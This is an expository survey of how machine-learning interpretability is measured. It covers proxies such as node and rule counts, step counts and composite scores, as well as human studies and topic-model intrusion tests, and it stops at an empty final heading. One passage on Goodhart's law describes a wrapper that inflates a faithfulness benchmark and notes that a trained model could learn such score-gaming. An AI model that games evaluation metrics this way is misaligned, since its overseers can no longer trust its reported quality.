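# Measuring the interpretability of machine learning models: objective measures, subjective judgement and the cost in accuracy

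## What interpretability means and why it is hard to measure

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand, for a given purpose, how a model reaches its outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. For example, a bank gives a learning algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm returns a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her, a regulator may want to check the model for discrimination, and the engineer who maintains it may want to find out why it fails on certain customers.

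Accuracy is easy to score. The bank sets aside 1,000 old loans that play no part in training, runs the model on them and counts how often the prediction matches what the borrower did. The share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy, and any two people who do the count will get the same number. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the usual scores need only predictions and true answers, so anyone who asks for interpretability as well must want something that those scores leave out. Nobody has an answer key for it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), an attempt at a formal theory, locates the gap in the mathematics of training. Training normally looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the error as small as possible:

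$$\arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(f(z;\theta), y)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ the input, $y$ the right answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the error. Asking for an interpretable model adds the condition that $f$ is "interpretable" for $h$, where $h$ is whoever has to understand it. Unlike the terms in the formula, "interpretable" has no exact definition.

### The basic terms, on one small tree

A decision tree is a model in the form of a flowchart. A tree for loans might first test whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of yearly income. If they do, it tests whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and predicts default if so and repayment if not. If the debts are lower, it tests whether the applicant has held the current job for less than six months, and predicts default if so and repayment if not. This tree has seven nodes, made up of three tests and four end points. In models of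 tabular data, a feature is an input variable, so the tree's features are the debt ratio, the missed payments and the time in the job. Researchers who study neural networks also use "feature" for a pattern that an internal unit, or a direction in the network's internal activity, responds to.

One way to measure how understandable this tree is would be to count its nodes. Another is to give someone the tree and ten new applicants, ask them to predict the tree's output for each, and score their answers. Both are objective measures, meaning numbers that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. An objective measure is either a quantity computed from the model or a person's score on a task with right answers. The prediction task estimates simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. A subjective measure is a person's report of how understandable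 the tree seems, such as a rating from 1 to 7. The node count is a proxy when a researcher reports it in place of interpretability itself because it is easy to compute.

Another approach is inspection, which means looking at all or part of a model and judging what it does, without a scored task. Someone who inspects the loan tree may notice that, oddly, an applicant with heavy debts and no missed payments passes even in the first week of a new job, while an applicant with hardly any debts fails because of a new job. Neither the node count nor the test score would reveal this.

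An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true, and faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model computes. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that her savings are too small. She may well believe this, which would make the explanation plausible, but it is not faithful because the tree contains no test on savings.

A bank can often predict loan outcomes better with many trees than with one. An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of several models, called ensemble members, by voting or averaging. Few people would read through an ensemble of five hundred trees that vote on every loan. Quite different trees may also predict loan outcomes about equally well. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. It is named after the film in which witnesses give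 conflicting accounts of one event.

### What "subjective" can mean

People who call interpretability subjective may be making any of three complaints. The evidence may be an opinion, such as a rating. Interpretability may also depend on the reader. For example, a loan officer can quickly understand a decision tree that would confuse someone who has never heard of a debt ratio. Or the result may depend on the researcher's choices, such as printing only three trees out of five hundred, or counting a tree's nodes when measuring its depth would have produced a different ranking.

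A measure can be subjective in one of these ways and objective in another. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people could predict a model's outputs. They recruited undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. Checking whether a student's prediction was correct requires no opinion, but readers without that training would probably have scored differently, so the result depends on the reader as well as the model. A node count requires neither opinion nor a reader, but choosing to count nodes is still a judgement. Informal inspection can be subjective in all three ways. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on computed measures of explanation quality, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that it yields highly subjective results and encourages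 researchers to pick favourable examples.

### Levels of evaluation, and several properties under one word

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called a system interpretable if it can explain or present what it does in terms people can understand. They observed that most evaluation at the time relied on the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

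In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, experts do their real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and researchers check whether the doctors make fewer errors. In human-grounded evaluation, the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to change the output (counterfactual simulation). Later work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses a variant in which people predict the output for an altered input. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, only a proxy such as the depth of a tree. These levels don't match the division between objective and subjective measures, because human-grounded evaluation includes both opinions about which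 explanation is better and scored tests such as forward simulation.

Each level is easier to carry out than the one above and relies on it for its validity. Doshi-Velez and Kim would use a proxy mainly where experiments with people have already validated it. Much of the field skips that validation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Some 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. The classification is rough (it agreed with the human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers), but the gap is far too wide for classification errors to explain. Proxies also lack a common unit. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counts non-zero coefficients in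 linear models and nodes in trees, and compares models only within each family, because nobody knows how many coefficients are as hard to read as one node.

Lipton raises a different problem, which would remain even if every study used real experts. The word "interpretability" covers several properties. Some concern transparency, or how the model works. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and step through its calculation in reasonable time, which is a stricter sense than the one defined above. A model is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. Transparency can also mean that the learning algorithm is well understood, as when there is a proof that training a linear model ends in a unique solution. Post hoc explanations are a separate category. They give useful information about a finished model without showing how it works, for example by pointing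 to similar past cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can understand directly rather than relying on explanations of opaque ones.

The loan tree shows that a model can have some of these properties without the others. If its features were renamed "variable 17", "variable 4" and "variable 31", a person could still trace every prediction by hand, but could not tell what any part of the tree meant. In a very large tree, each test may be in plain English and each prediction may need only a dozen steps, but the whole tree is far too big to take in. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. The meaning of a single weight can also depend on which other features the model includes.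 For example, the coefficient that links vaccination to the risk of flu can change sign depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

An experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) supports the scepticism about calling whole families of models interpretable. Some of the text models it tested were linear models, which add up one weight per word and which researchers tend to call interpretable without further argument. Participants could edit texts and watch the predictions and explanations change. Afterwards they predicted the models' outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations had not helped, even for the linear models.

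### Obstacles to an objective measure

Explanations usually have no equivalent of the labels used to measure accuracy. To judge whether an explanation is right, someone would already have to know how the model reached its output, and for a large neural network that is what the explanation is meant to show. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives this as the reason faithfulness is so hard to check. Suppose a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for the label "dog" highlights the grass. Either the model relies on grass or the heatmap method is broken, and the viewer cannot tell which by looking. The model and the method can each be sound or flawed, and Dembinsky and colleagues mark only one of the four combinations in which a viewer who goes by appearances reaches the right conclusion. The loan tree avoids this problem because the tree is a complete description of the model, but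 how much of that description a reader takes in is still an open question.

How easily a model can be understood also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect users' experience to determine how much information they can group into one familiar unit, so the same tree is in effect shorter for a loan officer. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the rater's cultural background. One way to avoid this variation is to leave the reader out of the definition. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability by a model's structure, independent of data and of knowledge of the subject. On this view, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value its constant takes. This definition is stable and would permit a single number per model. But the loan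 tree would keep the same number after someone replaced its feature names with codes, and most people who need to read the tree would object to that.

The reader's purpose matters as much as who the reader is. A nurse has seconds to see why a model flagged one patient, while a scientist may have days to learn what it does in general. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that the kind of explanation people preferred changed with the task. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One version of the AI showed four similar meals as its explanation, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the task was to guess what the AI would decide, 62% of 183 people preferred the version with similar meals. When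 the task was to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, 63% of the 65 people who saw explanations preferred the version with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people have to study the explanations to guess the AI's decision, but can skip them when making their own.

Even for a fixed reader and purpose, one component of understanding can improve while another gets worse. In the second of those experiments, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants still answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% of the time with ingredient lists, yet they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they could then predict the model's output, though their estimates were too imprecise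 to rule out a link. Trust, preference, prediction and error-catching did not all rise and fall together here, so one cannot be assumed to stand in for the rest, and averaging the four would require someone to choose the weights.

A proxy can also stop tracking its target once people optimise it, a pattern that economists call Goodhart's law. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated it on a standard test of faithfulness for models that classify text. There an explanation is a set of highlighted words, $\hat{e}$, and the test deletes those words from the text $x$ and records how much confidence the model loses in its predicted label $\hat{y}$:

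$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus \hat{e})$$

One test scores highlighted words by how much a model's confidence falls when they are deleted, since it should fall if those words mattered. Hsia and colleagues raised this score by wrapping a model in a second program that recognises texts with words missing. The wrapper leaves the model's output unchanged for an intact film review, but sets the confidence in the original label to zero when the highlighted words are deleted. With one common highlighting method, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it. Nobody would deploy such a wrapper in good faith, but a model trained to raise the score could learn similar behaviour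 without anyone intending it.

### Fix a task, or drop the concept

One reply to all this is that the obstacles tell against a universal measure and leave a specific one untouched. Choose the readers, the task and the point of comparison, and interpretability becomes an ordinary quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

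$$p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability that a person who has seen the explanation guesses correctly what the model will do on a held-out input, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the same probability for a person who has not seen it. Replace the guess with a repaired error and the same subtraction measures usefulness for debugging. Moshkovitz and colleagues would go on to validate cheap automatic scores against such tasks, one task at a time.

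The best example of what this approach can achieve is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which compared six vision models: two trained on labelled pictures, and four foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained without such labels. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split each model's internal activity into thousands of features, each meant to respond to a single pattern. Participants studied images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected it to respond, or described in words what it represents. The 377 participants gave about 13,400 usable answers. On a scale where chance is 50, the larger of the two models trained on labels scored 86 for clicks, and the four foundation models of the same size class scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions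 for DINOv2, so a survey of impressions would have ranked it first, but this foundation model came last for clicks and for agreement between different people's descriptions.

Colin and colleagues also show that a fixed task needs careful design. In an earlier protocol, people chose which of two new images activated a feature, and they were right 83% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It fell only to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because people could rule out the wrong image. Measured from those baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50. The new click test avoids that shortcut, but its answer key is a heatmap from an explanation method, so the lack of ground truth is still a problem, though a milder one. A second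 heatmap method broadly preserved the order of the models, which supports the results but doesn't prove them.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, takes the opposite view and argues that the concept is too unclear to be relied on in this way. Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" leaves open what a person should understand: the prediction, the process that produced it, or the grounds that justify it. The last two are easy to confuse. Krishnan compares giving a full causal account of a neural network's output to answering a question about one's reasons with an account of one's neurons firing (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*). Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can establish that any technical quantity formalises it. This objection is serious for a measure such as the node count, because a more careful count would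 not answer it.

Krishnan also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and that other means exist. A bank worried about discrimination can compare refusals and errors across groups of applicants without anyone having to understand the model. On this argument, insisting on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. *Justifiability and AI* similarly defends justifiability as a goal worth pursuing in its own right. Within the field, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) partly share this view in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They keep the term "interpretability" but would judge the research by the decisions it makes possible.

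Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", and the philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, and so worth having and measuring even before someone has decided what to use it for. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, add that interpretability can be worth defining even though other solutions exist. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given what is probably the better answer, arguing that people need explanations where they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. A comparison across groups detects discrimination only against the groups that someone thought to compare, whereas a person found the loan tree's odd treatment of new jobs by reading the tree with no particular test in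 mind.

Both camps can accept a score on a well-designed task. They disagree about whether scores on different tasks have enough in common to share one name, as they would if they all reflected a single latent property. This is partly an empirical question. In the study by Colin and colleagues, scores on the clicking and describing tasks put the models in much the same order (correlations were above 0.8, though for only six models). In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people guessed the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation, at 64%, but were much better at catching its mistakes with one kind than with the other.

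## Rule sets: measuring interpretability by size

The most common objective measure of interpretability is size. Researchers count the rules in a rule set, the conditions in each rule, the nodes of a tree or the non-zero coefficients of a linear model, and treat the smaller model as the more interpretable one. Besides being cheap, a count can steer training, which would be difficult with scores from human volunteers. A learning algorithm that would otherwise minimise only the error can minimise

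$$\text{error} + \gamma \cdot \text{size}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much extra error the researcher will accept to remove one rule. For a model that adds up weighted rules, size is the number of weights that are not zero. That number is awkward to minimise directly, so RuleFit, a popular algorithm described by Kanamori (2023), in *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble*, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. This pushes many weights to zero, but it means that training works on a proxy for a proxy.

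For a long time, hardly anyone compared the size of a rule set with what readers could do with it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

### Size and steps in two small models

The loan tree described earlier has seven nodes. Written out as rules, it becomes four rules with two conditions each, such as "if debts exceed 40% of income and the applicant missed a payment, predict default". A linear model could use the same three features:

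$$\text{score} = 1 - 4 \times \text{debt ratio} - 2 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.1 \times \text{months in job}$$

The model predicts repayment if the score is above zero. It consists of four numbers, so by size it looks simpler than the tree.

Now take an applicant with debts of 30% of income, no missed payments and eight months in the job. A person using the tree asks whether the debts exceed 40% (no) and whether the job is less than six months old (no), and reaches "repayment" after two comparisons. With the linear model the same person has to work out

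$$1 - 4 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 8 = 0.6$$

This takes seven steps: three multiplications, three additions or subtractions, and a comparison with zero. The tree is therefore simpler when measured by steps. The two measures disagree more as models grow. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 2,047 nodes but needs only ten comparisons to make a prediction, while a linear model with just five features needs eleven steps.

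The steps also differ in difficulty. *Human knowledge models* proposes restricting learning to models that people can work out in their heads, which excludes linear regression because it requires multiplying decimals. The permitted models combine at most four yes/no variables, each used once, with at most four operators such as AND and OR. Even the loan tree is excluded, because its condition for default, "heavy debts and a missed payment, or light debts and a new job", uses the debts variable twice.

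Counting the conditions on a path through a tree can also overstate how much a reader needs to know. Suppose a tree predicts repayment whenever debts are low, and otherwise predicts repayment only if the applicant missed no payments. An applicant with high debts and no missed payments follows a path with two conditions, but the second alone guarantees the prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off a model by hand can contain any number of such redundant conditions, and that a computer can remove them efficiently for decision trees and ordered lists of rules.

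### Aliens, recipes and medicines

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on which kinds of size matter to readers of decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules recommended food or medicine to aliens. One example, paraphrased from a longer write-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recommends spices, or vegetables with grains, if the alien is calm, or is nodding while it is sunny. Nobody has prior beliefs about what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, which let them change one property at a time.

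They varied three kinds of complexity. The first was size. A rule set had two, five or ten lines, and each recommendation had two or five terms. The second was the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. A set had one, three or five of these, which were either defined under their own names or written out in full wherever they were needed. The third was repetition, meaning how often the alien's observed traits appeared in the rules, which ranged from two to five times.

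Lage and colleagues ran two experiments on each kind of complexity, one with recipes and one with medicines, and recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each experiment. Participants did three tasks: in simulation, they worked out what the rules would recommend; in verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules; and in the counterfactual task, they decided whether the answer would change if one of the alien's traits were different. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time (for correct answers only), and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, which participants gave before learning whether they were right. They excluded anyone who failed both rounds of practice questions, and six people who spent over five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the 900 participants, so the results describe people who were already fairly comfortable with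 logical rules.

The regressions give the following changes in response time, in seconds:

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the alien's traits | +1.9 | +0.9 |

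Going from one new concept to five therefore slowed readers by about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten slowed them by eight or nine. Repetition affected readers least, and its small effect was not statistically significant. This matters for designing learning algorithms because earlier methods for decision sets tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which Lage and colleagues regard as equivalent to reducing repetition. The evidence on size is a little weaker than the evidence on concepts. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of lines and terms were significant only for recipes, but the p-values in their table show significance only for medicines.

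Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help, since a name lets the reader remember one thing instead of several, but participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower with them. Each name needs a line to define it, but at roughly one second per line, an average of three extra lines would explain only about three seconds of the delay. They suggest that people may prefer to work out an answer from one long line rather than two short ones, or that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. A simple count would not capture either effect. The named version has more lines and the written-out version has longer ones, so either could rank as simpler depending on what the researcher counts.

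Ratings of difficulty mostly followed response time. They rose with the number of lines, terms and concepts, and people found counterfactual questions harder than simulation. This supports subjective measures more than the meal experiments of Buçinca and colleagues did, in which people preferred the explanations that served them worse. But the ratings may instead reflect a dislike of slow questions, because participants received a flat $3 and every slow question lowered their hourly pay.

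None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think participants therefore took longer when a task was difficult instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy dropped sharply. The instructions can therefore affect whether the difficulty of using larger models shows up in accuracy or only in response time.

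The kinds of complexity ranked the same in all three tasks, so Lage and colleagues conclude that future studies could save money by using only simulation. That seems reasonable for tasks that, like these three, amount to running the rules by hand. It is less clear that the ranking would hold for finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model, which they leave to future work.

### Do step counts predict performance?

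Lines and concepts only exist in rule sets, whereas steps can be counted in any model that a computer runs. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether the number of steps predicts how well people can work with a model. They modified the prediction code of a standard software package so that it counted every operation. In a decision tree, each test costs three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the path has ended, and one to compare. The end point costs two more, so a path with $d$ tests takes

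$$3d + 2$$

operations. In their example tree, an answer after five tests takes 17 operations and an answer after ten takes 32. By this method every prediction of the loan tree takes eight. The hand count above gave two, and both are legitimate counts of steps.

A thousand people then worked through a tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total the reader converts into a probability) and a small neural network, using worksheets that required only arithmetic. All the models classified artificial data with at least 99% accuracy, so none looked easy just because it was crude. Participants first computed each model's output for one input, then gave its output after one of the input's values changed slightly. Guessing would have been right half the time on each question. Friedler and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had done their best.

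| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer on the first input as the number of operations rose, as expected, since the worksheets made them carry out the operations one by one. They also took longer on the changed input, though that pattern was clearest for decision trees. Their accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. There was no clear trend within logistic regression or within neural networks, perhaps because the counts varied less within each. The counts for those two kinds of model did not overlap, so we can't tell from these data whether people did worse on neural networks because of the extra steps or because of something else about them. Friedler and colleagues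 conclude that the measure could let researchers compare other models without a user study. The experiment gives some support for this among decision trees, but very little for comparisons between families of models, where a common unit would be most useful.

A later variant counts only what a single prediction needs. Kanamori works with rule ensembles, in which each rule has a weight and the model adds up the weights of the rules that an input satisfies. Rules that the input does not satisfy add nothing, so Kanamori leaves them out of the count. The training method penalises the average share of a model's rules that an input satisfies:

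$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\text{rules that input } n \text{ satisfies}}{\text{rules in the model}}$$

An algorithm could lower this fraction by padding the model with rules that almost never apply, so Kanamori also penalizes the total number of rules. On census data about income, RuleFit produced eight rules, of which an average input satisfied 3.8. The new method produced seven, of which an average input satisfied 1.1, and its accuracy was 84.2% against RuleFit's 83.0%. The two models are almost the same size by total rules, but the new one is less than a third as large by rules satisfied. Someone predicting by hand still has to check every rule to find out which ones apply, though, and the effect of each extra line in the alien experiments suggests that this checking takes effort. The number of rules satisfied is therefore a better measure for an applicant who receives only the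 relevant rules from a computer than for an auditor who has the full list.

### When people prefer longer rules

A model that predicts repayment for everyone has no conditions, so it is as small as a model can be and anyone can apply it, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a loan decision. Fürnkranz and colleagues use this kind of example to separate comprehensibility from plausibility, both of which size is supposed to capture. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They describe plausibility as inherently subjective, and their definition of it is close to the one used here.

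Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They used learning algorithms to produce 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. They chose these topics so that people could follow the rules but not reliably check them. Each pair generally had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Through a crowdsourcing service, 390 participants gave nearly 3,000 judgements of which rule in a pair seemed more plausible, on a five-point scale. Rule length made no difference in two of the four domains. In the other two, people weakly preferred the longer rules.

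Longer rules may appeal to people because they mention more of what people expect to see. Fürnkranz (2024) gives an example about strokes in slides on rule learning. The usual search method found rules based on the Barthel index, a score for how well a patient manages daily activities, and on fibrinogen, a clotting protein. An alternative method also included age, blood pressure and cholesterol, which most people would look for in an explanation of a stroke. Fürnkranz and colleagues also relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. If that is the cause, the extra conditions persuade people without giving them a better reason to believe the rule.

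According to the slides, the experiment provides no evidence that shorter rules are better understood. That is true, but it could not have provided such evidence, because participants never had to apply a rule. The experiment does show that minimising length is a poor way to make rules convincing. It leaves open whether short rules are easier to use, though the alien experiments suggest that they are, at least in terms of speed.

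Other studies are often cited in support of larger models, and they also measure different things. Lage and colleagues cite a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson as finding that larger models were sometimes more interpretable. The survey recorded how understandable models seemed to people, and on at least one of its two data sets, the more complex models seemed less understandable. Lage and colleagues also cite a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. This study is the more serious challenge to size as a measure, because it concerns what people understood. Leaving out part of what a system does makes an explanation shorter, but its readers will have wrong beliefs about that part.

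A count of conditions also doesn't reflect what the conditions are about. "African capital" and "at least 22 companies or organisations" each count as one condition in a rule about quality of life, but people in an earlier study rated rules like the first as much more plausible. More recently, researchers have tried to correct for this by asking people how well they understand each input variable and training models to balance those ratings against accuracy.

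### Mixing size with other scores

Size may be only one part of interpretability, and some researchers combine it with other quantities in a single number. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, add up three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$I = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{predictivity} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{stability} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{simplicity}$$

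The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ sum to 1. Predictivity is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of a naive guess, such as always predicting the average. For stability, the algorithm learns two rule sets, $R$ and $R'$, from separate halves of the training data, and the score is the share of rules that they have in common:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{2\,|R \cap R'|}{|R| + |R'|}$$

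Two halves of the data would almost never yield exactly the same numerical thresholds, so Margot and Luta first sort the thresholds into bins. To measure simplicity, they count the conditions in all of a model's rules. The simplicity score is the smallest count among the algorithms being compared divided by the model's own count, so the simplest model gets 1.

Margot and Luta compared five algorithms on six data sets with numerical targets. They gave the three scores equal weight for convenience, and say that finding the best weights needs more work. SIRUS, an algorithm designed for stability, came first on all six data sets. The table shows how their average scores for one data set, on ozone levels, change when recalculated with other weights. The first column lists the weights for predictivity, stability and simplicity, in that order, and the highest score in each row is in bold.

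| Weights | Regression tree | RuleFit | Node Harvest | Covering Algorithm | SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.59 | **0.63** |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.34 | **0.74** | 0.49 |
| 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.55 | **0.69** | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55 | **0.67** | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Depending on the weights, four of the five algorithms can come first, and RuleFit goes from last place to first, even though the underlying scores are the same in every row. An auditor who wants short rules and a forecaster who wants accurate ones might both have good reasons for their weights, but the resulting number then depends as much on their priorities as on the models.

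Simplicity is scored relative to the simplest algorithm in the comparison, so adding an algorithm can change how the others rank even when the weights stay the same. With equal weights, the Covering Algorithm scores 0.59 on the ozone data and the regression tree scores 0.56. Suppose someone adds a sixth algorithm whose rules have half as many conditions as those of the simplest of the five. The other simplicity scores halve, and the regression tree now ranks above the Covering Algorithm, with 0.54 to 0.43. Margot and Luta warn that the score is only meaningful within a given set of algorithms, and that a hundred rules with one condition each get the same simplicity score as one rule with a hundred conditions.

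Even when the formula is fixed, a summary of the results can mislead. Margot and Luta name RIPPER, an algorithm that learns one rule at a time, as the most interpretable of three methods on three classification data sets. But in their table, an ordinary classification tree scores higher than RIPPER on two of the three data sets, 0.71 to 0.59 and 0.79 to 0.53.

Including predictivity is the oddest part of the design. Margot and Luta argue that accuracy gives people confidence in a model, which may be so, but people can be confident in a model they don't understand at all. Including predictivity also makes the score useless for measuring how much accuracy is lost by making a model more interpretable, because higher accuracy itself raises the score.

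## Topic models: asking people to find the word that does not belong

Two topic models with fifty topics each are the same size, so counting their parts does not help anyone choose between them. A topic model is a statistical summary of a large collection of documents. The learning algorithm identifies words that tend to occur in the same documents, and nobody specifies the subjects in advance. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. People usually see only a topic's most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) shows one topic from New York Times articles that includes "computer", "technology" and "internet", and another that includes "film", "theater" and "director". An article about downloading films might be a mixture of the two.

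Political scientists and historians use these models to find out what a collection is about, so the topics have to make sense to them. According to Chang and colleagues, most papers on topic models either printed some topics as evidence that they made sense or simply asserted it. Inspecting a few printed topics is weak evidence, because a model with a hundred topics will usually contain some good ones. The papers also reported numbers, but these measured prediction. A common one was held-out likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on. It depends only on those probabilities, so a model could score well even if nobody could make sense of its topics.

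### The two intruder tasks

Chang and colleagues proposed two tests with people. The first, word intrusion, starts with the five most probable words of a topic. The researcher adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people can't spot it just because it is rare. A participant sees the six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Most people find the intruder at once in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" but can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

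The score for topic $k$ of model $m$ is its model precision, the share of raters who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}^m_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i^m_{k,s} = \omega^m_k\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of raters, $\omega^m_k$ is the intruder, $i^m_{k,s}$ is the word that rater $s$ picks, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the rater picks the intruder and 0 otherwise. If six of eight raters find the intruder, model precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.17 on average. One topic in the experiment consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight raters picked "taxis". The model had placed that word in the topic, so at most one rater found the real intruder, and model precision was at most 0.125.

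The second test, topic intrusion, checks whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. A participant reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the fourth is a random choice from the topics with small shares. The participant picks the topic that does not belong. The score, called topic log odds, penalises a wrong choice more heavily if the model gave the chosen topic a large share:

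$$\text{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta_{d,s}\right)$$

where $\hat\theta_{d,*}$ is the intruder's share of document $d$ and $\hat\theta_{d,s}$ is the share of the topic that rater $s$ picks. Suppose the intruder has a share of 1%, six of eight raters find it, and the other two pick a topic with a share of 20%. Each of those two contributes $\log(0.01/0.20) \approx -3.0$ and the other six contribute zero, so the score is −0.75. If everyone finds the intruder, the score is zero. In the experiment, the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high. The article "Book" scored low because it touches on history, science and commerce.

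### Better predictions, worse topics

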